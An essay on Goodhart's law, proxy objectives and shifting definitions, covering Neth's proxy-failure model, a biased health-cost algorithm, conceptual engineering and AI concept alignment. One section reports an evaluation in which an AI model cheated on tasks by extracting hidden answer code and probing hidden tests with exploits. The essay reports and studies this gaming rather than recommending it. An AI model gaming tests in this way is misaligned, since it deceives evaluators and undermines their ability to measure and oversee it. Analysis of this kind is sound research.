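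In the two-feature example, suppose that beauty could fall as low as −10. Optimizing the proxy would then take *x* to about 4.32 and *y* to −10, for a total of about −5.68. The extra ten units of ugliness would have raised happiness by 0.07.

Neth has two objections to compactness. The first is that the theorem depends on what the floors happen to be. The example satisfies compactness, yet the proxy still improves on (2, 2) because *y* can't fall below zero. So we can't tell from compactness whether a particular proxy will do harm in the world as it is. The second is that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If that value is zero, every state has a utility of at least zero, so the region contains everything that fits the budget, and without floors it is unbounded. But proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

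He shows this by passing *x* + *y* through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 and preserves their order. Compactness now fails, but the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to the corner where *y* is zero. The loss shrinks from about 2.4 to a little over 0.01.

Neth suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every available state where true utility is highest, at least one of the features missing from the proxy is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy drives all the missing features to their floors, so when Minimal Balance holds, doing so can't lead to the best state. The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state has 3.32 units of *y*. Minimal Balance fails if true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the proxy is *y* and both floors are zero. The best state is then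 (0, 5), where the missing feature, *x*, is at its floor. Optimizing the proxy leads to that state, so leaving out *x* does no harm.

*Actual Balance* compares the proxy's result with the starting point. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor at the start, and every available state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. It holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2).

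Which condition matters depends on the government's alternative to using the proxy. If it could find out what its citizens value and pursue that directly, it should compare the proxy's result with the best state. In the example, the proxy falls short by about 2.4, so finding and maximising true utility would be worthwhile if doing so used up less utility than that. If the government can only use the proxy or do nothing, it should compare the proxy's result with the starting state. Using the proxy lowers true utility by 1.75 from a start at (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from a start at (2, 2).

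Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. A fair settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to everyone who was absent from the talks. He supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well rounded and that there is often some reason for how things are. This is plausible for a university department whose papers have some originality to lose, but less so where the starting point is very bad. For example, a man who hardly leaves his chair may gain from trying to walk more steps even if he neglects everything else about his fitness.

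The results also concern only the long run. The model does not determine how quickly the missing features fall, or whether anyone will push a proxy far enough for the harm to appear. Neth accepts this limit and points out that something other than the optimisation could make things better or worse in the meantime.

### The target has to stay put

The proof that missing features fall to their floors depends only on the proxy, the budget and the floors, not on *u*. In Neth's example, beauty would fall to zero even if nobody had ever cared about it, though we need *u* to call that a failure.

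We have to apply the same *u* before and after the move to measure the loss. The loss from (3, 3) is the difference between 6 and 4.25, both found by adding *x* and *y*. If people came to care only about *x* during the move, they would call it a gain of 1.25. One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that a "stationary" list of numbers, reduced to a single value, could capture human preferences in general. The assumption of a single value is much easier to drop than the assumption of stationarity.

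Compactness requires a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit, like temperature, which we can state in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, because changing the numbers makes no difference if the order stays the same. Neth notes that this ranking can have gaps. Minimal Balance requires only a best state, or a set of equally good ones, and the states below can be in any order. So someone who thinks it absurd to put a number on beauty can still accept the argument against maximising happiness alone.

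Because the ranking can have gaps, a goal can be partly unsettled and still be a target fixed enough to judge a plan by. People who disagree about how much beauty should count will still agree that going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) is a loss, as long as they all give beauty at least half the weight of happiness. Similarly, the runner may not have decided how to balance her heart against her knees, so some outcomes are in *U*, the set her goal leaves open. But a plan that destroys her knees for a barely measurable benefit to her heart fails on any balance she would consider. To criticize the plan, we only need the comparison between where she started and where it takes her to be settled, and to stay settled while she follows it.

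So even if concepts partly fix a goal, the proxy-failure argument is safe when it relies on clear successes and failures. It becomes uncertain when it depends on cases in *U*, or on cases that people decide by using the proxy itself.

### Three kinds of target

The number of people with smallpox is a target that doesn't depend on how anyone measures it. If a health ministry rewards districts for reporting fewer cases, an official can lower the figure by closing the clinics that report them, while people go on catching the disease. All four of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms can occur here. Better reporting could close the gap between reported and actual cases, but redefining "case" wouldn't change how many people have the disease. Davies's advice to target what you care about works well for goals like this. He thinks "teaching to the test" is a failure to test for the outcomes you want.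 This assumes we can say what those outcomes are without referring to the test.

When the measure defines the target, there can be no gap between them. A grower who wants Extra Fancy apples reaches her target whenever her apples meet the ministry's definition. She can't end up selecting for noise, and the grade can't diverge from its definition, even at extremes. In Neth's model, the proxy leaves out no features. She can bribe the inspector, but that only makes the inspector's record false; it doesn't make her apples Extra Fancy. Her customers may find the apples tasteless, but then they are judging the grade by another goal, such as eating a nice apple.

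Institutions can easily escape Goodhart's law by defining their goal as a value of the measure, which is a reason to be suspicious when they do. Suppose a law requires a central bank to keep the annual rise in the consumer price index at 2%. Legally, the bank succeeds if the index rises by 2%. Davies describes the index as a controversial and inaccurate measure of inflation, and his complaint makes sense only if there is a real rise in the cost of living that the index can get wrong. The bank can therefore meet its legal target while households face a rise that the index misses.

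The third kind of target moves towards the measure while people are optimising the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the cobra effect, the snake breeder's goal moves this way. Once the regulator offers a reward, his new goal is his old goal plus the regulator's metric. The regulator's own goal doesn't change, so she can still see that the scheme has failed. In value capture, by contrast, the metric becomes part of the goal of the person who was supposed to judge the result.

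Neth describes a university department that maximises its publication count and floods the journals with variations of the same paper. At first, most members of such a department might think that the count overrates them. Suppose the department then hires and promotes people by the count for fifteen years. Most of its members may now sincerely believe that a successful researcher is one who publishes a lot. The gap between the measure and their idea of success has closed, although the papers are no better than before. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, and the people who disagreed retired.

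So agreement between a measure and people's judgement is good evidence for the measure only if they didn't learn to judge from it. The dean would do better to ask researchers in the same field who have never worked under the count, or to look at what the department said about its best work before the count began.

A target can move towards a measure without getting worse. The department may never have considered whether repeating someone else's experiment is a research success, and the count may have led it to take such work seriously. That would settle a case in *U*, and the older members need not feel they had lost anything.

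The target can also move away from the measure. Neth mentions the dispute in which an AI system passes some test of intelligence, such as playing chess, and sceptics reply that this isn't what they meant by "intelligence". Their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks the sceptics are often reasonable, because a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence, and a system that passes it without being generally intelligent has exposed a fault in the proxy. This defends a sceptic well if she can say what the chess program lacks and would have said the same before it won. But if she decides what intelligence requires only after each new result, her target moves away from every measure that a system satisfies, and the gap between target and measure will remain however much the systems improve.

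## What happens to a proxy objective when a definition changes

Sceptics who move the goalposts whenever an AI system passes a test are changing a definition, but people also change definitions for good reasons. Suppose a city wants safe streets and judges its progress by the number of injuries that people report to the police. Four different things could happen to its "definition of safety":

- Officials learn that many injured cyclists never call the police, so they add hospital records to the count. They have *corrected* the measure, and they still mean the same thing by a safe street.
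- They realise they never decided whether a street is safe if nobody gets hurt only because parents are too frightened to let their children cross it. They decide that it isn't. They have *refined* a goal that was too vague to cover the case.
- A new mayor announces that a safe street is one where traffic keeps moving. He has *replaced* the goal and kept its name.
- Serious crashes become rare, and clerks gradually start to record scraped knees as injuries. Nobody decided this, but the standard has *drifted*.

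A correction leaves every outcome where it was among the clear successes *S*, the clear failures *F* and the unsettled cases *U*. A refinement moves some outcomes out of *U*. A replacement overturns settled cases, as when the mayor moves a street where traffic never stops and a child dies every month from *F* to *S*. Drift is defined by how the change happens rather than by which outcomes move, so it may turn out to have refined the goal or replaced it.

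As with the parents choosing a school, it can be hard to tell whether the officials have refined their goal or recognised what they wanted all along. But nobody has to settle that question before rejecting the mayor's definition.

### The same states under a different goal

We can compare these changes using Neth's example of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), where true utility is *x* + *y* and the budget is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. The best state, (3.32, 3.32), is worth 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to (4.25, 0), which is worth 2.40 less. Neth calls this difference the *ideal proxy loss*. He keeps true utility and the proxy fixed, so the calculations below, which change one or the other, are our own.

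Suppose the government finds a rough way to measure beauty and corrects its proxy to *x* + *y*/2. Maximising the new proxy gives about (3.74, 2.74), where happiness takes up twice as much of the budget as beauty. By the original standard, the value of this state is 6.47, so the loss falls from 2.40 to 0.17, even though the proxy gives beauty half the weight it should have. Even a weight of one tenth would cut the loss to about 1.60. Crude corrections help this much because adding beauty takes little of the budget when there is hardly any of it.

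Neth also discusses changing the proxy repeatedly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much true utility changes when slightly more of the budget goes to that feature. At (4, 2), for example, a little extra spending does about four times as much good on beauty as on happiness. They prove that, under their compactness condition, the world approaches the best state if the proxy always tracks the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity and the other features stay constant. Neth objects that this would require measuring every feature and true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

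He finds a more modest procedure plausible, at least for public policy. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better one. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. But their judgment of this has to stay independent of the proxy, and it may not in a department that has long hired by publication count.

The government could instead replace its goal and announce that only happiness ever mattered. The shortfall at (4.25, 0) then drops from 2.40 to 0 because the new goal scores the same state differently, whereas the correction reduced the shortfall by moving the world to a better state.

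Suppose that *x* + *y* was only a working assumption, because people had never settled how much beauty should count. After thinking about it, they conclude that beauty should count twice as much as happiness, which refines the goal to *x* + 2*y*. The best state is now (2.74, 3.74), worth 10.21. The old balanced optimum is worth 9.97, about 2% less than the best state, and the state that maximised happiness is still worth 4.25, about 58% less.

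This table gives each state's shortfall as a percentage of the best available value under four goals:

| State | *x* + *y* | *x* + 2*y* | 2*x* + *y* | *x* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy *x* maximised (4.25, 0) | 36% | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| Proxy *x* + *y*/2 maximised (3.74, 2.74) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Balanced (3.32, 3.32) | 0% | 2% | 2% | 22% |

The state pushed furthest towards happiness loses the most when the new goal gives more weight to beauty, and gains when it gives more weight to happiness. But a government that doesn't yet know how people will refine the goal has a reason to stay near the balanced state. As long as neither feature counts more than twice as much as the other, the balanced state is at most about 2% short, while the happiness-only state could be 17% to 58% short.

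The safety of the balanced state depends on the shape of the budget. If the budget were *x* + *y* ≤ 5, so that one unit of beauty always traded for one unit of happiness, the balanced state (2.5, 2.5) would score 25% below the maximum under either *x* + 2*y* or 2*x* + *y*. That loss is not negligible, though it is smaller than the 50% that a happiness-only state would lose if beauty came to count double.

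### Categories that widen as their members become rarer

Drift is easy to miss because nobody announces it, but psychologists have produced it in the laboratory. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people widen a category as its members become rarer. In the first of its seven experiments, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share stayed at half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and remained there.

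The group that saw a steady share of blue dots judged each shade much the same at the end as at the start. The other group called more of the in-between shades blue at the end. The researchers report this shift as curves and regression coefficients, not as a simple percentage. It still happened when they warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when they cut the share from 50% to 6% all at once. The shift reversed when they made blue dots more common.

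In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers told some of them to judge a colour the same way if they saw it again. They also offered some of these students a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent people in the study. Both groups still widened the category. The regression coefficient for the difference from students who saw a steady share of blue was 22.0 with no special instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with both the instruction and the bonus offer. The bonus offer may have reduced the drift, but the instruction alone doesn't seem to have helped.

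The effect also appeared with more complex concepts. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students judging computer-generated faces began to see a threat in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated how ethical the proposals were. They found some ambiguous, such as a proposal to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause it. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start.

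Someone who presses "blue" more often may not have a new concept of blue. The students might have felt that they ought to use both keys fairly often, although the warning gave them a good reason not to. Rarity also doesn't always widen a category. People searching a scene for a particular object often miss it if it rarely appears. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) examines whether the widening is universal or depends on context.

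Levari and colleagues say that the change occurred "when it should not have", but also that questions like "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answers. Both can be right. Most of the shift was in the middle of the range, among cases we could put in *U*. A student who draws the line slightly nearer to purple is not mistaken about colour. But if she draws it in one place on Monday and another on Friday, she can't use her own counts to tell whether blue dots have become rarer.

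The researchers suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their success for this reason. The city might halve its serious injuries while the number its clerks record stays the same. The same process could hide a failure. If a proxy that leaves out beauty makes beautiful buildings rare, people may start to call plainer buildings beautiful and underestimate what they have lost. The experiments don't test this, but a city could check for it by giving its clerks a shuffled mix of old and new cases with the dates removed. If they classify the old cases differently from the clerks who first recorded them, the standard has probably changed.

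### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for extra-care programmes, which include dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They compared its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' later health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

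The algorithm was meant to measure health need, but it predicted each patient's medical costs, which are easy to find in insurance claims and usually higher for sicker people. It predicted costs well. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later medical costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race. The difference arose because it predicted costs, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. So the more accurately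 the algorithm predicted costs, the more it underestimated Black patients' needs.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The total-cost algorithm's high-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions algorithm's group. Changing the prediction therefore changed the high-risk group's racial makeup much more than its share of costs.

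The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced predicted cost with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### A time horizon that depends on what counts as cheating

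METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into a different difficulty in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person. The evaluation used over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

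METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

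METR usually marks a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours but also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

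These estimates are all for the same model. The largest is more than 23 times the smallest because of a decision about what counts as completing a task. That decision matters much less for a model that rarely cheats, since there are few attempts to reclassify. METR can therefore apply the same rule to every model and still get results that become harder to interpret as models cheat more.

### The charge of changing the subject

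The health system could have defended its algorithm by saying that it had always used "need" to mean future cost. We would then have to ask whether it was explaining what it had meant or giving a new goal the old name. In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a similar question about Carnap's method of explication, which replaces vague concepts with more exact ones. Strawson thought that if an everyday concept puzzles someone, giving her a different concept changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

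Philosophers working on *conceptual engineering* have tried to answer Strawson. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) includes both assessing concepts and proposing improvements to them in this field. Someone who finds a defect in a concept can keep the concept as it is, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. Strawson's charge matters most to someone who claims to have improved a concept, because she has to explain why it is still the same concept.

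One answer appeals to what people use the concept for. Carnap replied to Strawson that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred jobs, while a specialist needs a tool that does one job well. If the new concept does the job people wanted the old one for, and does it better, they can reasonably say that they are still talking about the same subject. Sally Haslanger and others have developed related ideas about the purposes our concepts serve. One weakness is that people often want a concept for several jobs, and anyone can choose the most convenient one after the change. The mayor might say that people only ever wanted safe streets so that they could get to work. To test this claim, we need evidence from before the change, such as what residents complained about at public meetings.

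Herman Cappelen argues that a subject is broader than any exact definition of it. Two people can disagree about whether cheese is a dessert and still be talking about the same thing, and later generations can continue the argument after the definition of dessert has changed. This seems right, and it explains how people can refine a definition and still be talking about the same goal. But it doesn't set a clear limit on how much the definition can change.

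Replacing the original goal with a different one can also be right. If "need" is too unclear to use, a hospital might instead select patients by their chance of an emergency admission in the next year. It would only have to disclose the change and stop citing its earlier success at finding patients in need as evidence for the new rule.

### How thermometers improved without a standard to copy

A critic might say that nobody can call one definition of health better than another without already knowing what health is. Early physicists had much the same problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its volume with its temperature, which required a reliable thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* in *Inventing Temperature*.

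People set thermometers containing different liquids to agree at 0° for freezing water and 100° for boiling water, but the instruments disagreed in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a lecture handout on the book, lists a reading of 50° for mercury where alcohol read 44° and water read 26°. If someone had defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, mercury would have been right by definition, much as maximising happiness is a perfect objective once happiness is the only goal.

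On Chang's account, people began with their feelings of hot and cold. They trusted tubes of liquid at first because the liquid generally rose when things felt hotter. Later they trusted the tubes enough to overrule their feelings. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer gives a single reading, and it gives you a reason to distrust your hands without rejecting most of what you learned from them before.

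In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He varied how he made thermometers of the same type and checked whether they still agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed better. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this kind of agreement a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Agreement was not proof, because air thermometers could all be wrong in the same way, and Regnault could always have varied something else. He also had to judge how much agreement was enough.

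Chang calls the whole process *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. This gives some support to people who want to improve their concept of health without first having a perfect one.

Thermometers, though, may have come to agree because they were all measuring one property, and health may not be a single property. If measures of health never agree, doctors will have to decide how much each should count, even with better instruments.

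### Telling an improvement from a moved goalpost

The debate over Strawson, the history of thermometers and the arithmetic together suggest four questions to ask about a new definition:

- Did people already want the old concept for the job that the new definition does better?
- Does the new definition keep the clear cases, or give a reason for changing one that people could have accepted beforehand?
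- Do measures that don't depend on each other agree better under it?
- If we score the situation before and after by the same definition, do we still find an improvement?

The move away from cost in the health algorithm does well on the first question, because health systems used the scores to find patients with complex needs and did not invent that purpose to criticise the algorithm. Predicted total cost was a doubtful guide even for saving money, which Obermeyer and colleagues accept was part of the programmes' purpose. They report that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care.

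The new definition also keeps the clear cases. Few people would have denied beforehand that, other things being equal, a patient with five active chronic conditions needs more care than one with four. Several measures also indicated that the old scores were wrong. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same scores. These measures are not completely independent, because illnesses often occur together, but they don't come from insurance bills.

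The 84% improvement is based on the same count of excess chronic conditions before and after, so it doesn't come from a change in the measure. It may still overstate the new index's benefit a little. The researchers had measured health by counting active chronic conditions, and if the index uses that count too, it should do well on a test based on it. A smaller gap in blood pressure or blood sugar would be stronger evidence.

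Replacing cost was therefore mostly a correction, but choosing its replacement also involved some refinement. Suppose one patient has six mild conditions, and another has a single condition that is likely to put her in hospital next month. Whether the first needs more help may well have been in *U*, and the avoidable-cost and chronic-conditions algorithms would often rank the two differently. Need is itself a proxy, because health systems want to help the patients who will *benefit* most and assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. A perfect measure of need would give high priority to a very sick man whom no nurse can help, even though enrolling him would not serve the programme's goal.

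With GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer to the first question depends on what someone wants the time horizon for. A company that wants software written should count a stolen answer as a failure, because it still doesn't have the software. METR was trying to measure what the model is capable of, and the usual rule of counting cheating as failure works less well for that. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it legitimately, so marking the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break out of a test environment might count some of the same exploits as successes.

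The clear cases support the usual rule over counting cheating as success, because extracting the expected answer from hidden source code isn't solving the problem in any ordinary sense. Other attempts may be harder to classify, and METR notes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions don't make clear whether a shortcut is allowed, using it could belong in *U*.

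The estimates disagree as widely as thermometers that read 11, 71 and over 270, so it would be a mistake to pick one and treat it as the true value. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. This evidence is weaker than a robust time horizon would have been, partly because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores.

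METR had its rule before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not choose the 11.3-hour estimate to make the model look weak. It also published the other two estimates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. Anyone using the 270-hour figure to measure progress would have to count earlier models' cheating as success too. Otherwise some of the apparent progress would come from the change in scoring.

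## When an AI system's concepts differ from ours or change

METR could decide what counted as solving a task, but a model might still treat a shortcut as allowed when the people who wrote the task did not. More generally, an AI system may sort cases differently from the people it works for, and it can then get their goals wrong even if it has plenty of data on their behaviour and predicts the world well.

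In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. She doesn't yet have the concept of volume, so she thinks the tall glass holds more. If an adult gives her the short glass as her fair share, she may protest. An observer who assumed she understood volume might conclude she was greedy, even though she only wanted an equal share.

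### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns how to act. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it. The observer sees a path ζ, which is a series of situations and actions, and works out how probable each candidate reward function *R* is:

P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*)

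P(*R*) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and P(ζ | *R*) is how likely a person with that reward function would be to take that path. To calculate P(ζ | *R*), the observer usually assumes that the person plans fairly well and knows the task's true dynamics *T*, or what each action leads to.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe how an observer can misread a person's preferences. Alice wants a coffee and would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food chain where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can only reach through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will wrongly infer that she prefers the chain.

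Their remedy is to infer Alice's reward function and her picture of the task together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*)

Here *T̃* is the task as she construes it, in the sense that Ho and colleagues gave to "construal" in their maze experiments.

Rane and colleagues compared the two methods in simulated mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks with pale notches, which a walker could pass through like Alice's unlocked building. They ran four simulated walkers through three mazes each, one walker for each combination of preferred goal and whether the walker understood the notches. When the walker understood the notches, both methods did about equally well. The hardest case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches. She reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two, where she could see no way to pink.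 The standard method gave a confident but wrong result, that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly identified pink.

It could do so because in one maze she could reach pink without a notch. In the others, a walker who wants yellow takes much the same route as one who wants pink but sees no way to reach it, so no inference from those mazes alone could tell the two apart.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had understood the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preferred goal correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the true difference could easily be smaller. The instructions also told participants that walkers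 might miss the notches and that a goal could then seem inaccessible. The study therefore shows that people can use this possibility when told about it, but it doesn't show that they would think of it unprompted.

### How much a misread picture can cost

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the cost of ignoring construals, which they take from earlier work by Viano and colleagues. Suppose one system learns how to act from Alice's behaviour while allowing for her construal, and another assumes that she sees the task as it is. In the real task, the difference between the rewards they collect is at most

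γ|*R*|<sup>max</sup> / (1 − γ)² × max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁

|*R*|<sup>max</sup> is the largest reward for a single step. The discount rate γ determines how much later rewards count, so if γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value. The last term is the largest mismatch between the true and the construed dynamics. To find it, take each situation and action, add up the differences between the probabilities that *T* and *T̃* give to each outcome, and choose the biggest total.

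If γ is 0.9 and |*R*|<sup>max</sup> is 1, the first factor is 90. Suppose a door always opens but Alice thinks it sticks one time in twenty. The actual and believed probabilities differ by 0.05 for "opens" and by 0.05 for "sticks", so the mismatch is 0.1. The limit on the gap is then 9, and the maximum total reward is 10. A small error about what someone believes could therefore, in principle, lose nearly all the reward.

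The limit may be far above the actual loss. In the bakery story, Alice is certain that an open building is locked, so the mismatch is 2, its maximum, and the limit is 180. Since nobody could lose that much, the formula gives no information about her case. The simulations are better evidence than the formula that the problem occurs.

Throughout this work, *R* stays fixed while the construal varies. Alice wants the bakery's coffee both before and after someone tells her about the unlocked building. The study therefore shows that an observer who misreads a person's concepts can misread her goals. It doesn't show that her concepts make her goals what they are, although the paper opens with the claim that what a person is "even capable of valuing" depends on her concepts. To test that, the researchers would need a walker whose standard of success depended on how she sorted cases. For example,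 Alice might want "a proper breakfast" without having decided whether a pastry counts, and learning about the building wouldn't settle that question.

The construals were also simple. A walker either understood the notches or didn't, and the researchers gave the joint method both possibilities in advance. They accept that real situations have far more features and that a hand-written list of construals would not be enough.

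### When an agent replaces its model of the world

An AI system's concepts can also change after someone has given it a goal. An *ontology shift* is a change in the basic concepts an agent uses to describe the world. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses her faith in God and finds that many of her goals are obsolete or even meaningless.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have specified in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its utility function no longer has anything to apply to. The programmers could have avoided this by rewarding a thermometer reading, because the new physics doesn't change what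 the agent receives from its sensors. De Blanc rejects this option. The reading is only a proxy for what the programmers want to happen in the room, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. Let *U* be the utility function on the states of the old model. The procedure looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. The utility of a new state is then the average of *U* over the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

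The procedure looks for φ together with a second map, from the old model to the new one. A good pair of maps allows each model to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. A program adjusts both maps to make the total error as small as it can.

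De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five cells. The third column of the table shows the utilities that de Blanc's map produces for this goal, and the last column shows those it produces for a goal he doesn't consider, standing in the second cell from the left.

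| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the map makes the middle cell half as good as success, which nobody ever wanted. The figure comes from the cell's position between two cells that were in the old model.

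Even the first result depends on why the programmers wanted the agent in a particular cell, which the models leave out. In the four-cell corridor, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" were the same place. In the five-cell corridor they are different, and de Blanc mentions that stopping one cell short of the right-hand end might be a possible, if strained, interpretation of the goal. His map is correct if the programmers wanted the agent by the door on the right, but the strained interpretation is correct if they wanted it under a lamp three steps from the left. The utility function specified only which cell they wanted, so the structure of the two models isn't enough to decide between these interpretations.

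De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones.

### The pointers problem

In de Blanc's example, one agent changes its mind about the world. The AI researcher John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty between a person and an AI system in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such things *latent variables* because a model uses them to explain the data, but the data include no direct observations of them. Wentworth claims that human values are functions of the latent variables in people's own models.

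People want others to *be* happy, and would not be satisfied if an AI system merely made those others look happy. This is hard to reconcile with another reasonable idea, that "happy" is a variable in people's models and need not appear in a complete physical description of the world.

An AI system that ignores the first idea will optimise people's impressions. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She doesn't notice a genocide unless a picture shows it in a news report, so the system infers that she wants to keep mass killings out of the news. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead of their results helps only if she can predict what the actions would do. Some actions may not fit into her model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

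The second idea leads to a dilemma. If the AI system uses her model of the world, it will repeat her mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may not include the things she values. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

Suppose a woman leaves food at her grandmother's grave to keep the ghost content, and then stops believing in ghosts. She might stop leaving the food, or she might carry on out of respect for the dead or because she realises that it comforted her mother. The facts about ghosts aren't enough to determine which of these comes closest to what she cared about. Her earlier wishes may show which, but they may not, since she never had to separate the ghost from the respect and the comfort.

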